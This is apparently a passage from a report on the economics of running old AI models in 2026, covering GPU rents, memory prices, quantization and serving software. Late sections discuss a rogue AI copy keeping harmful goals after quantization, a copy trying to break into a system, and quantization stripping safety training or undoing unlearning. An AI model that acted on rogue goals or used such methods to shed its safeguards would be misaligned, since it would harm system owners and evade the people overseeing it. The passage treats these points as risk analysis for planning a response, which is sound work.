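Press reports from October disagree about how much H100 rents had risen since January. Asianet Newsable gives 35%, with 160% for the H200 and 120% for the B200. Another iXBT article, *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia*, gives 54%, 143% and 111%. Both cite the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which used Ornn's data. The firm's original post, *Charts of the Week* (Sternstein, 2026), compares rents with those at the start of the year, and also with what each chip would rent for if its price had fallen in a straight line over six years. In the second comparison, rents are 9% to 143% higher. The iXBT article gives the same two numbers, 9% for the A100 and 143% for the H200, as increases since January. It almost certainly mixed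 up the two comparisons, so 35% is the better figure for the H100.

The 35% figure describes only one index. Depending on the measure and the months, H100 rents rose by about 40% or didn't rise at all. S&P Global Energy, whose Platts division has long published reference prices for oil and gas, announced daily price assessments for four NVIDIA chips in late 2026. These may eventually give buyers a common standard.

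The A100, on sale since 2020, also became more expensive. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* reports that its spot price rose 20% between March and September 2026. By September, customers were renting 90% of the A100s on offer, up from 74%, even though suppliers were offering 13% more. It was still cheap, at $1.02 to $1.58 an hour according to Zeoli.

Not every old chip became more expensive. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* tracks advertised prices at 75 providers. Between October 2024 and November 2026, the median for chips from 2024 or later rose from $2.12 to $5.45, and the median for chips from 2020 to 2023 rose from $1.35 to $1.60. For chips from before 2020, it fell from $1.77 to $1.06. The mix of chips on offer changes from month to month, so these medians are only a rough guide.

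For part of 2026, finding chips was harder than paying for them. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or H200s early that year, half the providers it asked were sold out, and some renters were subletting parts of their clusters.

### Purchase prices

The clearest price record for a single product is for NVIDIA's RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card with 96 GB of memory. The New Indian Express reports that the card cost about $8,565 at its launch in March 2025, $13,250 earlier in 2026, and $16,000 by August, an increase of 87% in a year and a half.

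Three of these cards can hold the 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 405B. They would have cost about $25,700 at launch and $48,000 in August 2026, excluding the rest of the computer. Offsetting an 87% price rise takes about 19 months at Epoch's 49% a year for arithmetic, but more than seven years at the 9% a year that Del Sozzo and colleagues found for memory. The comparison is rough because those trends come from data-centre chips, but it suggests that the shortage has hurt people who need memory far more than people who need arithmetic.

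The evidence for gaming cards is less clear. The RTX 5090 launched in January 2025 at $1,999, and Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* describes it as selling for "$4,920 above" that price. Taken literally, that means $6,919. The phrase more likely means that the card sells for $4,920, which is still about two and a half times the launch price.

Data-centre buyers face increases too. Tom's Hardware reports in *Nvidia reportedly warns biggest customers of 15% price hikes on AI servers* that NVIDIA's biggest customers are expected to pay over 15% more in many cases for Blackwell systems and the next generation, Vera Rubin, shipping from early 2027. Smaller buyers are unlikely to get better terms.

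A seller in China quoted 3.4 million yuan for an H100 server in September 2026, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000*. That equals 40 months of rent at the highest rate for the same kind of server in the Yangtze River Delta, 85,000 yuan a month. This was a single quote, and American export controls restrict the supply of such chips to China. But it is consistent with a wider rise in prices. Shanghai Metals Market's *H200 Cluster Demand Emerges, Whole-machine Warranty Premium* reports that prices for complete servers had risen three months in a row.

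### The memory shortage

AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a faster and more expensive form of the DRAM that ordinary computers use as working memory. Manufacturers make both from the same silicon wafers, but HBM needs roughly four times the wafer area for the same capacity, according to Tom's Hardware. So when a factory switches to HBM, the supply of ordinary memory falls by much more than the supply of HBM rises.

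Micron, Samsung and SK Hynix make about 90% of the world's DRAM. They have been shifting production to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which Engadget says sells for about 30% more. A Samsung executive expects HBM to make up nearly 30% of DRAM output in 2027, up from 20% a year earlier.

Ordinary DRAM became scarce as a result. Analysts estimated that contract prices rose by 90% to 95% in the first quarter of 2026 and by another 58% to 63% in the second. Together, those increases would triple the price in six months. A 32 GB memory kit for a home computer cost around $392 in August, up from between $110 and $140 a year earlier. The increases also affect AI servers, which contain a lot of ordinary memory alongside the HBM on their chips.

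The shortage pushed up rents indirectly. According to SemiAnalysis, server makers raised prices by much more than their costs had risen. Some cloud companies then delayed or cancelled new clusters because the expected returns no longer justified the cost. Their customers had to compete for chips already in use, just as demand was growing quickly from image and video generation and from AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own.

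Suppliers expect the shortage to continue. Micron's chief executive said supply would be "much tighter in calendar 2027 and 2028" than in 2026. SK Hynix's chief executive expects 2027 to be the worst year for supply in the industry's history, and its chairman said production would fall about 20% short of demand until at least 2030. The research firm TrendForce also expects a tight market through 2027.

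Memory makers benefit when customers believe this, since worried customers sign long contracts at high prices. The contracts are better evidence than the forecasts. Micron has reportedly sold 75% of its HBM for 2027, at prices its chief executive calls much higher than in 2026, and a Korean investment firm says Samsung has sold almost 80% of its memory output for that year. High memory prices therefore look close to certain in 2027, but the outlook for 2028 is much less clear.

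### Why old chips kept their value

Chips rarely lose value because they wear out. Zeoli cites records from an American supercomputing centre that replaced 0.36% of its A100s and 0.82% of its H100s per year. Google Cloud kept its P100s in service until September 2026, nine years after it introduced them.

Older AI chips usually lose value because newer chips compete with them. If a new chip does three times as much work as an old one and rents for $6 an hour, a customer who can get either should pay at most $2 an hour for the old one. As new chips improve, that limit falls. The A100 followed this pattern for years. Amazon charged $4.10 an hour for it in 2020, and its price has since fallen by about 18% a year on average.

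The rent on new chips limits the rent on older ones only if customers can get the new chips at the quoted price, and in 2026 many could not. By March, customers had booked all the new capacity due before August or September, and AI laboratories were renewing their H100 contracts, so few older chips came back onto the market. Rents on the new chips were also rising, which raised the limit for the old ones.

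Ornn calculated the cost of running Llama 2 70B, an older dense model, on fully used chips at September 2026 rents. A million output tokens cost $0.16 on a B200, $0.26 on an H100 and an estimated $0.28 on an A100. The B200 was the newest of the three and the cheapest per token, yet customers were still renting 90% of A100s, which a shortage of B200s would explain.

Old chips are good value for some models. On gpt-oss-120b, a mixture-of-experts model from OpenAI, a million tokens cost $0.12 on an A100, $0.15 on a B200 and $0.27 on an H100. Different groups measured the A100 and H100 with different set-ups, which may explain part of the gap between those two. Better software also supports the price of old chips, because a chip that produces more tokens per hour is worth more to a renter.

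Old chips are valued partly for their memory. iXBT reports that the 32 GB version of the V100, a chip almost ten years old, now sells at a premium of about $200 because it can still run medium-sized language models.

The price increases of 2026 did not reverse the technical progress. An H100 was as fast in October 2026 as it had been a year earlier, and a B300 still had more than three times the H100's memory. Computing became more expensive because the same chips cost more. Prices can fall again once supply catches up, and the engineering gains will remain.

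### How long the rise could last

Rents have fallen sharply after a shortage before. Renting an H100 cost more than $8 an hour in the summer of 2023, when laboratories were competing for the first deliveries. Just over two years later, a one-year contract cost $1.70 an hour.

Prices showed signs of falling again at the end of 2026. SemiAnalysis reported that contract prices for B300s and GB300s fell 10% in November, in many cases their first monthly drop, according to IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'*. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX rents out AI chips and wants to rent more, replied that prices were still rising for large, well-connected blocks of chips and falling for blocks of fewer than about 5,000. Sen reports that SpaceX cut its Blackwell rents for smaller customers from around $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, and offered H200s for early 2027 at about $5, well below Ornn's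 $6.53. Musk has an interest in how people see this market, but SpaceX's price cuts support what he said about small blocks. A restarted copy of Llama 3.1 405B needs 16 chips at most, so its operator would rent in the part of the market where prices were falling.

Ornn's estimates of long-term rental prices are also below current prices for most chips. In August 2026, its price for a five-year H100 contract was 60% of the one-month price, which implies that the fourth and fifth years would cost 47% as much as renting now. Those two years would cost 31% as much for the B200 and 74% as much for the A100, which has already lost most of its value. These are analysts' estimates rather than offers, and long contracts normally carry some discount, but they suggest that few people expect 2026 prices to last five years.

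GPU rents could fall steeply. Ken Griffin, founder of the hedge fund Citadel, compares the AI boom to the telecoms boom around 2000, when companies laid more fibre than anyone needed and prices collapsed. In IBTimes UK's *'Freefall'*, he predicts that GPU rents will collapse too if supply overtakes demand, and the investor Michael Burry agrees. Rents could fall that far because an installed chip costs very little to keep running. Zeoli puts the cost at about $0.40 an hour for an A100 and uses the same figure for an H100. In a glut, owners would be better off renting chips out at 50 cents an hour than switching them off, even if they never recovered what they had paid. Supply is growing fast. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of the chips sold each quarter grows by a factor of 2.5 a year.

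The argument for a lasting rise is that making more chips may not be enough to bring rents down. Data centres also need electricity, and the investor Chamath Palihapitiya blames limits on power for the high price of H100s. New chips can't be rented out until there is power to run them. Demand could also keep pace with supply. SemiAnalysis argued in the spring, when prices were rising fastest, that if AI tools return five to ten times what they cost, rents could go much higher before customers cut back. The November figures fit that argument less well.

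This argument is strongest for memory, because new factories take years to build and manufacturers have already sold most of their 2027 output. The sceptics mostly expect prices to ease later. The head of the computer maker Acer thinks memory prices could level off in 2027 as cheaper Chinese memory arrives, but they would still be several times higher than in 2024. Experts quoted in the South Korean press don't expect a large increase in supply until 2029.

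Rents will therefore probably fall before purchase prices. Owners of existing chips can cut rents as soon as customers become scarce, while the price of a new machine depends on the cost of its memory. Renting chips to run an old model for a few weeks may be cheaper in 2027 than in 2026, but anyone who wants to own the machine could be waiting until 2029 for a lower price.

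## Quantization: fitting the same model into less memory

Someone who can't afford more memory can shrink the model by quantizing it, and the conversion costs little. For an old model released at 16 bits per weight, quantization cuts the memory needed to between a quarter and a third of the original with little loss of quality. This saving can be made only once. Below about 3 bits per weight, most methods noticeably reduce quality, first on long tasks.

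### Rounding a row of weights

The basic method splits the weights into small groups, often of 128 neighbouring weights. The largest weight in each group determines a scale, which is the size of one rounding step. The converter divides every weight in the group by the scale, rounds to the nearest whole number, and stores the whole numbers and the scale. When the model runs, the chip multiplies each whole number by the scale to get roughly the original weight.

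Four bits can represent 16 values. A simple scheme uses 15 of them, for the whole numbers from −7 to 7. In this made-up row of eight weights, the largest weight, ignoring sign, is 0.70, so the scale is 0.70 ÷ 7 = 0.10.

| | | | | | | | | |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original weight | 0.12 | −0.70 | 0.33 | 0.04 | −0.28 | 0.47 | −0.02 | 0.19 |
| Stored number | 1 | −7 | 3 | 0 | −3 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
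| Restored weight | 0.10 | −0.70 | 0.30 | 0.00 | −0.30 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Error | −0.02 | 0.00 | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.02 | +0.03 | +0.02 | +0.01 |

Ignoring signs, the errors average 0.021 per weight and total 0.17. Some of these errors cancel when the model multiplies the weights by its inputs and adds up the results. If every input is 1, the original row adds up to 0.15 and the restored row to 0.10, a difference of only 0.05.

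With 2 bits, the same method can use only −1, 0 and 1, and the scale rises to 0.70. Six of the eight weights become zero, and the average error is 0.15, seven times as large.

One unusually large weight can spoil a whole group. If the second weight were −7.0, the scale would be 1.0 and the other seven weights would all round to zero. Small groups limit the damage, but every group needs its own scale, which takes up space. *GPTQ* (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) reports that groups of 128 add about 0.15 bits per weight, so a "4-bit" file averages a little more than 4 bits per weight.

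### Using sample text to decide which errors matter

Plain rounding treats all weights alike, though some affect the output far more than others. GPTQ, the method that Frantar and colleagues introduced, runs 128 passages of web text through the model and records what goes into each layer. It then rounds the layer's weights one column at a time. After each column, it adjusts the weights it hasn't rounded yet to make up for the error so far. The aim is to find rounded weights *Ŵ* that minimise

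‖*WX* − *ŴX*‖²,

where *W* is the original weights and *X* the recorded inputs. The individual weights may end up further from their original values than under plain rounding, as long as the layer's output stays close.

The test model was OPT-175B, which has 175 billion weights. The table gives its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Bits per weight | Plain rounding | GPTQ |
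| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 (original) | 8.34 | 8.34 |
| 4 | 10.54 | 8.37 |
| 3 | about 7,300 | 8.68 |
| 2, in groups of 128 | not reported | 9.58 |

At 4 bits, plain rounding made the model perform worse than an unrounded model from the same family with 13 billion weights. At 3 bits, plain rounding made the model unusable, while GPTQ still gave usable results.

The conversion took 4.2 hours on a single A100, or $4 to $7 at September 2026 rental prices. GPTQ loads one block of layers at a time, so it can convert a model on a much smaller machine than the original needs to run. Conversion time grew roughly in proportion to the number of weights, which suggests about ten hours for Llama 3.1 405B. Conversion is a trivial part of the entry cost.

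*AWQ* (2023) reports that protecting only 1% of the weights removes much of the error. Its method uses sample data to find those weights, multiplies them by a factor before rounding, and divides the matching inputs by the same factor. In the row above, 0.04 rounds to zero. Doubling it to 0.08 makes it round to 0.10, and halving the input makes that equivalent to a weight of 0.05. The error falls from 0.04 to 0.01, and the file is no bigger.

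### Four-bit formats in recent chips

NVIDIA's Blackwell chips can multiply 4-bit numbers directly. Older chips such as the H100 have to expand 4-bit weights to a longer format first, so on those chips the shorter weights save memory and reading time but don't speed up the arithmetic.

Blackwell supports two main 4-bit formats, MXFP4 and NVFP4. Both use the values 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, with either sign. These values are closer together near zero, where most weights lie. *Bridging the Gap Between Promise and Performance for Microscaling FP4 Quantization* (Egiazarian, Panferov and colleagues, 2025) describes how the formats differ. MXFP4 uses groups of 32 weights, and each group's scale must be a power of two. NVFP4 uses groups of 16 and allows finer scales. Including the scales, MXFP4 takes 4.25 bits per weight and NVFP4 takes 4.5.

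NVFP4 also has one overall scale for each block of numbers it converts. *ScaleSweep* (2026) gives the formula for getting a weight back:

*restored weight* = *stored value* × *group scale* × *overall scale*.

The usual method sets the group scale so that the largest weight in the group becomes 6. On the made-up row, this gives an average error of about 0.016, compared with 0.021 for evenly spaced values.

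To gain speed from 4-bit arithmetic, the chip must also round the activations, the intermediate numbers that pass between layers. This does extra damage. Egiazarian and colleagues rounded both in Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model in the same family as the 405B, and averaged its scores on four tests of knowledge, arithmetic and language:

| Format | Average score | Share of original |
| --- | --- | --- |
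| 16-bit original | 78.9 | 100% |
| 8-bit | 78.7 | 99.6% |
| NVFP4, best method | 75.8 | 96.1% |
| MXFP4, best method | 73.7 | 93.3% |
| MXFP4, plain rounding | 69.3 | 87.8% |

Rounding the activations caused about half of the 4-bit loss, so someone who only wants to save memory can avoid that half by rounding only the weights. Large models kept more of their original scores, up to 98% or 99% in both formats.

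### Files with mixed precision

A quantized file can store different weights at different numbers of bits. In *Quantitative Analysis of Performance Drop in DeepSeek Model Quantization*, Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2025) quantized DeepSeek-R1 to an average of 3.59 bits per weight. In one sensitive set of layers, their version stores about 76% of the weights at 3 bits, 21% at 4 bits and 3% at 6 bits.

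Some files use fewer than 2 bits for some weights. *NariQ* (Kim, 2026) stores the input entries for rare tokens at 1 bit, since the model seldom reads them. An automatic procedure had also put 12 parts of the main layers at 1 bit. Moving them back to 2 bits brought the file's predictions 7% closer to the original's and added only 0.02 bits to the average, so Kim kept every main layer at 2 bits or more. Frantar and colleagues had some success with only three values per weight, reaching a perplexity of 9.20 on OPT-175B, but they needed groups of eight weights. The scales for groups that small take up so much space that the file is larger than a 2-bit one.

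### What the two example models lose

Zhao and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 on nine tests of mathematics, science, programming and general knowledge. DeepSeek released the model at 8 bits, so the 8-bit version is the baseline.

| Average bits | File size | Weighted average score | AIME 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 (original) | 671 GB | 85.8 | 77.5 |
| 4.82 | 404 GB | 85.2 | 75.4 |
| 3.81 | 320 GB | 84.3 | 72.5 |
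| 3.59, mixed | 301 GB | 85.5 | 75.4 |
| 2.70, mixed | 227 GB | 85.0 | 75.8 |

(The published file sizes are about 7% smaller, apparently because they count in units of 2³⁰ bytes.)

AIME is a mathematics competition for strong high-school students. Its 2024 exams have only 30 questions in total, and R1's scores varied by 3 to 6 points between attempts, so most of the differences in the last column could be chance. The averages are more reliable, and even at 2.70 bits, R1 lost only about 1% of its average score.

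Zhao and colleagues got far worse results from a 2-bit file of DeepSeek-V3, which is the same size as R1, made without such care. At 2.91 bits, slightly more than the best small R1 file, V3's average score fell by 9% and its AIME score dropped from 38 to 15. An updated V3's average fell by 15%. They didn't test the plain 2-bit method on R1, so differences between the models may explain part of the gap, but the choice of which layers to protect probably explains most of it.

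The 4-bit version of R1 fits on an ordinary eight-GPU H100 server, which was too small for the 8-bit original. It takes 71 GB on each GPU, including room for 32,000 tokens of text.

Results on smaller Llama models give a rough guide to how much accuracy Llama 3.1 405B would lose. The 8B model kept 96% of its score in NVFP4 with both weights and activations rounded. The 405B model is about fifty times larger and should lose less, because larger models in these studies usually did. A loss of 1% or 2% on ordinary tests at 4 bits seems a reasonable guess.

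### Long reasoning

A reasoning model may write more than 10,000 tokens before it answers, and each token depends on the ones before. Small errors could therefore build up in ways short tests miss.

In *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how quantization affects reasoning in models of 1.5 to 70 billion weights, mostly ones that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. With 8-bit weights, activations and key-value cache, the best method always scored within a point of the original model. When only the weights were quantized, to 4 bits, the 32-billion-weight model lost 0.8 points on average and the 1.5-billion-weight model lost 1.4. At 3 bits, the larger model lost about 3 points and the smaller one lost more than 10.

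Quantization reduced accuracy more on harder problems. With its weights, activations and cache all at 4 bits, the 32-billion-parameter model lost 4.2 points on AIME problems, 1.4 on a mixed set of mathematics problems, and nothing on primary-school arithmetic. Quantized models also gained less from being made to reason for longer, which Liu and colleagues attribute to errors accumulating as the text gets longer. The losses at 4 bits are modest enough that a 4-bit copy is still usable for hard mathematics.

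### Multi-step agent work

Agent work is harder still, because the model has to choose an action, read the result and carry on, often for hours. DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 software tasks, averages about 150 tool calls per task. Kim collected results on it for Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion weights, and added three new files. The last column compares each file with the 16-bit model in the same test set-up.

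| File | Bits | AIME score | DeepSWE tasks solved, relative to original |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16-bit original | 16 | 97.7 | 100% |
| Unsloth | 3.80 | | 93% |
| GSQ-RCO | 3.00 | 96.9 | 63% |
| GSQ-RCO | 2.50 | | 42% |
| Unsloth | 2.27 | | 32% |
| NariQ | 3.00 | 98.3 | 107% |
| NariQ | 2.50 | 96.5 | 105% |
| NariQ | 2.00 | 86.0 | 75% |

The 3-bit GSQ-RCO file is almost as good as the original model at competition mathematics but solves little more than 60% as many software tasks. A short test would not have shown this gap. There is little sign of it at 4 bits, where NVIDIA's NVFP4 version of the model solved at least as many DeepSWE tasks as the original.

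Most low-bit methods base their rounding on short pieces of web text. Kim instead used sessions in which the original model worked as an agent, and counted only errors on tokens the model had written. With that change and better use of the available bits, the model kept its agent skills at 2.5 bits. The result covers one model, with one attempt at each DeepSWE task, and the other files' scores come from a different test set-up. The scores above 100% are noise. But the gap between 42% and 105% at the same file size is too large for these problems to explain.

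*Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026) tested three models on tool use in Polish, from 8 bits down to 2. Performance collapsed below 3 bits in all of them, and the paper concludes that this threshold is a property of quantization rather than of the model. Kim's results suggest that it also depends on the quantization method, since the threshold for Qwen3.8-27B moved from somewhere above 3 bits to somewhere below 2.5.

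Quantization can also do damage that final scores don't show. In *Flat Score, Amplified Failures*, Jang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested models as telecoms customer-service agents solving problems with a simulated customer. Gemma-4-31B succeeded in 66.7% of cases at 16 bits and 65.4% at 4 bits, but the share of its tool calls that named a tool it didn't have rose from 19.5% to 38.3%. At 8 bits, that share did not increase.

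The score hardly changed because the benchmark allows ten failed calls before it ends the conversation, and the model usually had time to recover. If the limit had been two, the 4-bit version would have been 17 points behind. Most models in the study did not have this problem. Qwen-3.6-27B, for example, almost never called a missing tool at either precision. A quantized copy that can retry many times may therefore do as well as the original, but one allowed only a few errors, such as a copy trying to break into a system that locks it out after two, may do much worse.

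*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that 4-bit coding agents can keep their final accuracy while solving problems differently and failing in different ways. *SteerDistill* (2026) describes quantized agents that overlook conditions of the task and, for example, try to read a file before entering its directory. When the agents retried without help at the points where they had gone wrong, they chose a correct action only 9.6% of the time.

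### Why some models lose more

Models trained on more text for their size tend to suffer more from rounding. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained 465 small models and fitted the damage with the formula

*added loss* = *C* × (*D*^*a* ÷ *N*^*b*) × *e*^(−*P*/*c*),

where *D* is the number of training tokens, *N* the number of weights, *P* the bits per weight after rounding, and the other letters are fitted constants. The exponents *a* and *b* came out similar, so what matters is roughly the number of training tokens per weight. The last factor means that the damage grows exponentially as bits are removed.

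They suggest that a model trained on more text packs more information into each weight, so disturbing the weights destroys more. In a lightly trained model, much of the precision is unnecessary. *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) found a similar pattern in another family of models. The damage grew in proportion to the number of training tokens raised to the power 0.53, so doubling the training text raises the damage by about 45%.

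By this account, the 405B model should be easy to shrink. Kumar and colleagues put the smallest Llama 3 model, with 8 billion weights, at about 2,000 training tokens per weight. The 405B model was trained on a similar amount of text, so its ratio is only about 40.

The amount of training text may not be the true cause, however. *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (2025) followed open models through training and found that rounding damage jumped when developers lowered the learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) towards the end, regardless of how much text the models had been trained on. The type of training may matter too. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, QwQ-32B, which was trained to reason by reinforcement learning, lost 15 points on AIME problems at 3 bits, while a model of the same size trained on R1's output lost 10.

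Someone running an old model can't change how its developer trained it, so the dispute makes little practical difference to them. They can cheaply make several quantized versions and test which ones work.

### A saving that comes once

Quantizing Llama 3.1 405B to NVFP4 shrinks it from 810 GB to 228 GB, so it needs four H100s instead of 16. At the March 2026 contract price, the hourly cost falls from $37.60 to $9.40. If Kim's method works as well on this model as on one a fifteenth of its size, quantizing to 2.5 bits would save another 101 GB and allow two H100s, but leave almost no room for further reduction.

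The limit is partly mathematical. For numbers that follow a bell curve, information theory sets a minimum average squared error for a given number of bits. At 2 bits, that minimum is 0.063 of the numbers' variance, and Kim notes that existing codes already reach 0.069, so better storage formats can gain very little. Kim's results show that choosing more carefully which errors to make can still help, but each bit removed roughly quadruples the squared error.

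For a single user, quantization also lowers the running cost, because the chips read fewer bytes per token. Frantar and colleagues ran OPT-175B at 3 bits on one A100, and it was over three times as fast as the 16-bit version on five A100s. Each token therefore took about one-sixteenth of the chip time, though a better set-up for the five chips would have made the difference smaller. A host serving many users at once gains less unless its chips can also do the arithmetic at low precision.

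The saving depends on the precision at which the developer released the model. R1 was released at 8 bits, so a 4.82-bit file is only 40% smaller, compared with more than 70% for Llama. A model released at 4 bits offers no such saving. Developers are moving toward 4 bits, and *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes training in the 4-bit format from the start. Many frontier models of 2026 may therefore be harder to shrink, once they are old, than those of 2024 are now.

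GPTQ appeared in 2022, almost two years before Llama 3.1 405B, so a good 4-bit copy was possible within days of the model's release. Quantization therefore makes the model much cheaper to run than the original file would be, but has contributed little to any fall in cost since the release. The exception is recent progress below 4 bits, which contributes at most a further factor of two.

### Distillation and pruning

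Quantization keeps every weight of the original network in approximate form, while distillation trains a separate, smaller model to imitate the original's output. DeepSeek used 800,000 examples, mostly generated by R1, to train such models from existing Qwen and Llama networks. The 32-billion-parameter version, a Qwen network with some of R1's skills, takes up about 64 GB at 16 bits. It scored 79.9 on the nine tests that Zhao and colleagues used, compared with 85.0 for R1 itself quantized to 2.70 bits.

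Pruning deletes weights that seem unimportant. The remaining weights come from the original model, but the network is no longer complete and often needs retraining to recover lost performance.

*SteerDistill* trains a quantized model to copy the full-precision original on agent tasks, so the resulting weights are no longer just a rounded version of the original's. Methods like this also require running the original at least once on hardware with enough memory for it. Someone with only a small machine would have to use a simpler method or find a quantized model that somebody else had already made.

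### Whether the copy still behaves like the original

There is little reason to expect that rounding a rogue AI's weights would destroy its goals, so a quantized copy would still be worrying. In the study by Jang and colleagues, the 4-bit version of Gemma-4-31B made 1,646 calls to tools it didn't have, and only three of them named a tool that the original had never wrongly called. Rounding made existing mistakes more frequent but produced almost no new kinds. The proposed explanation is that rounding adds a little noise to every choice, which changes the outcome only when two options were already nearly tied, so strong preferences should survive.

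That study measured mistakes with tools, not goals or refusals. The evidence on refusals is more mixed. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) reports findings by Kharinaev and colleagues that quantization can remove a model's safety training while barely changing its ability to predict text. It also cites work in which some weaknesses appeared only after 4-bit quantization. According to *Silent Alarm* (2026), quantization usually weakens safety, but it can also make a model refuse more often, and moderate 4-bit rounding sometimes leaves a model as trustworthy as before.

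Quantization can partly undo unlearning, which is further training meant to make a model forget something. The 2025 paper cites an experiment in which quantization brought back up to 83% of the forgotten information. A likely reason is that unlearning changes the weights only slightly. If it moves a weight from 0.33 to 0.31, both values round to 0.30 at the scale in the example above, so quantization erases the change.

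Quantization could also undo other light corrections. If a developer fixed a model's bad behaviour with a small update, a 4-bit copy of the corrected model might behave more like the version before the fix. Goals that came from long training would presumably be spread over many weights and be much harder for rounding to remove. Nobody has shown this directly for a model with hidden or harmful goals, but for planning a clean-up it is safer to assume that a 4-bit copy has the same goals as the original and is nearly as capable of achieving them.

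## Serving software: more output from the same chip

Serving software loads a model's weights and schedules its computation on the hardware. Better software gets more tokens per hour out of the same chips, so an old model can become cheaper to run without any change to its weights. Most people who run open-weight models on rented GPUs use vLLM or SGLang, which are open source, or NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM. These programs save money by removing several kinds of waste.

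### Memory set aside and never used

Early serving programs reserved enough key-value cache for the longest conversation allowed, because a conversation's length can't be known in advance. Most of that space stayed empty. On a server with eight H100s running the 8-bit Llama 3.1 405B, a program that reserves room for 128K tokens per conversation can handle only six conversations at once, even if each one ends after 2,500 tokens.

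Paged memory management, which vLLM introduced in 2023 as PagedAttention, allocates the cache in small blocks as the text grows. With blocks of 16 tokens, a conversation wastes at most 15 tokens' worth of space, or about 4 MB, and the same server can hold around 360 of the short conversations.

The program can also keep a cache after an answer ends and reuse it for the next turn. This matters a great deal for agents, which send back the whole conversation each time they act. In *AgentX*, Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) replayed recorded coding sessions on DeepSeek V4 Pro. The median request had 88,000 tokens of input and 413 of output. Most of the input repeated earlier turns, and without the cache, the program would have had to process that part again.

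When caches outgrow the GPUs' memory, the program can move some of them to ordinary memory or solid-state drives. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) describes a test by the storage company WEKA and the cloud company Nebius, in which eight B300s handled 512 coding sessions at once. With caches only in GPU memory, the server spent 60% of its prompt-reading work on text it had already processed. Shared solid-state storage raised output per GPU-hour by a factor of 3.7. WEKA sells this kind of storage and chose a load far too large for the GPUs' memory, so most hosts would probably gain less.

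### Empty places in a batch

Batching uses one reading of the weights for many conversations, but it wastes capacity when answers differ in length. Suppose a program starts four answers together, with lengths of 100, 200, 300 and 1,000 tokens. If it waits for the longest to finish before starting any more, the batch takes 1,000 steps. It could generate 4,000 tokens in that time but generates only 1,600, so 60% of its capacity is wasted.

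With continuous batching, the program removes finished answers after every step and fills their places with waiting requests. In the example, this would raise output by up to 2.5 times if the queue were long enough.

### Unfinished work sent to memory and back

A GPU runs small programs, called kernels, one after another. Each kernel takes time to start, and it writes intermediate results to the GPU's memory that the next kernel has to read back. Engineers reduce both the startup delay and the memory traffic by fusing several kernels into one.

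Attention, the step in which the model looks back at earlier tokens, benefits most from better software when texts are long. For a prompt of 10,000 tokens, a simple program fills in a table of 10,000 by 10,000 scores for every head in every layer. At 16 bits per score, each table takes 200 MB. Fused attention kernels such as FlashAttention compute the table in small tiles, keep each tile in fast memory on the chip, and never write out the whole table. The result is the same apart from rounding.

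TileRT, the specialised program that serves one request at a time, fuses all of token generation into a single kernel that stays on the chip. SemiAnalysis measured it at 340 tokens per second for one user of GLM-5 with 8,000-token inputs on eight B200s. The best conventional program at the same precision reached 114 on newer B300s. Software alone can therefore triple the speed for a single user of a mixture-of-experts model.

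### Guessing ahead

Speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses ahead and the large one checks, uses arithmetic capacity that would otherwise sit idle while the chips read weights. The large model keeps the guesses up to the first one it rejects, then supplies the next token itself. If the large model accepts each guess with probability *a*, and the small model makes *k* guesses, the average number of tokens per pass is

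1 + *a* + *a*² + … + *a*^*k* = (1 − *a*^(*k*+1)) ÷ (1 − *a*).

With three guesses and an acceptance rate of 80%, a round produces an average of 1 + 0.80 + 0.64 + 0.51, or 2.95 tokens. If each guess takes 5% as long as a pass of the large model, the round takes 1.15 times as long as an ordinary pass, so the speed rises by a factor of 2.6. For a single user of Llama 3.1 405B on eight H100s, that would mean 128 tokens per second instead of 50, and about $41 per million tokens instead of $104. At an acceptance rate of 50%, the speed would rise only by a factor of 1.6.

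NVIDIA reported 108 tokens per second with Medusa, about 1.9 times the speed without guessing on the same chips. On these assumptions, that speedup corresponds to an acceptance rate of around 60%.

Unlike quantization, speculative decoding need not lower quality, because the usual rule for rejecting guesses gives every possible text the same probability as the large model would alone. DeepSeek-R1 comes with its own drafting module, the 14-billion-weight add-on, which uses a method called multi-token prediction. The Llama model would need a separate draft model, and its 8B relative is an obvious candidate.

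R1 should gain less than the formula suggests, because different tokens need different experts. If the choices were random and independent, checking four tokens would use 3.8 times as many experts as generating one, which would cancel the saving on reading the experts' weights. In practice, neighbouring tokens often share experts. The program also saves time on the weights that every token uses and on the fixed delays, which take up most of the time when serving a single user.

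The benefit of guessing depends on the speed a busy host promises its users. At low speeds, guessing adds little because large batches already keep the arithmetic units occupied. It helps more at high speeds, where the host would otherwise have to run very small batches. *The State of Scaling LLM Inference (NV vs. AMD)* (2026), which summarises SemiAnalysis' benchmark, reports that multi-token prediction cut the cost on GB300 chips from about $2.35 to $0.11 per million tokens at 150 tokens per second per user, a speed the system could barely reach without guessing.

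### Dividing the work among machines

A model can process all the tokens of a prompt together, which keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy. It generates the answer one token at a time, and the arithmetic units then mostly sit idle while data arrives from memory. When one machine does both jobs, a long new prompt can delay other users' answers. Large hosts often process prompts on one group of machines and generate answers on another, which lets them tune each group for its job. The first group has to send the key-value cache to the second, which requires a fast network. For Llama 3.1 405B, the cache is 31 GB after a prompt of 120,000 tokens.

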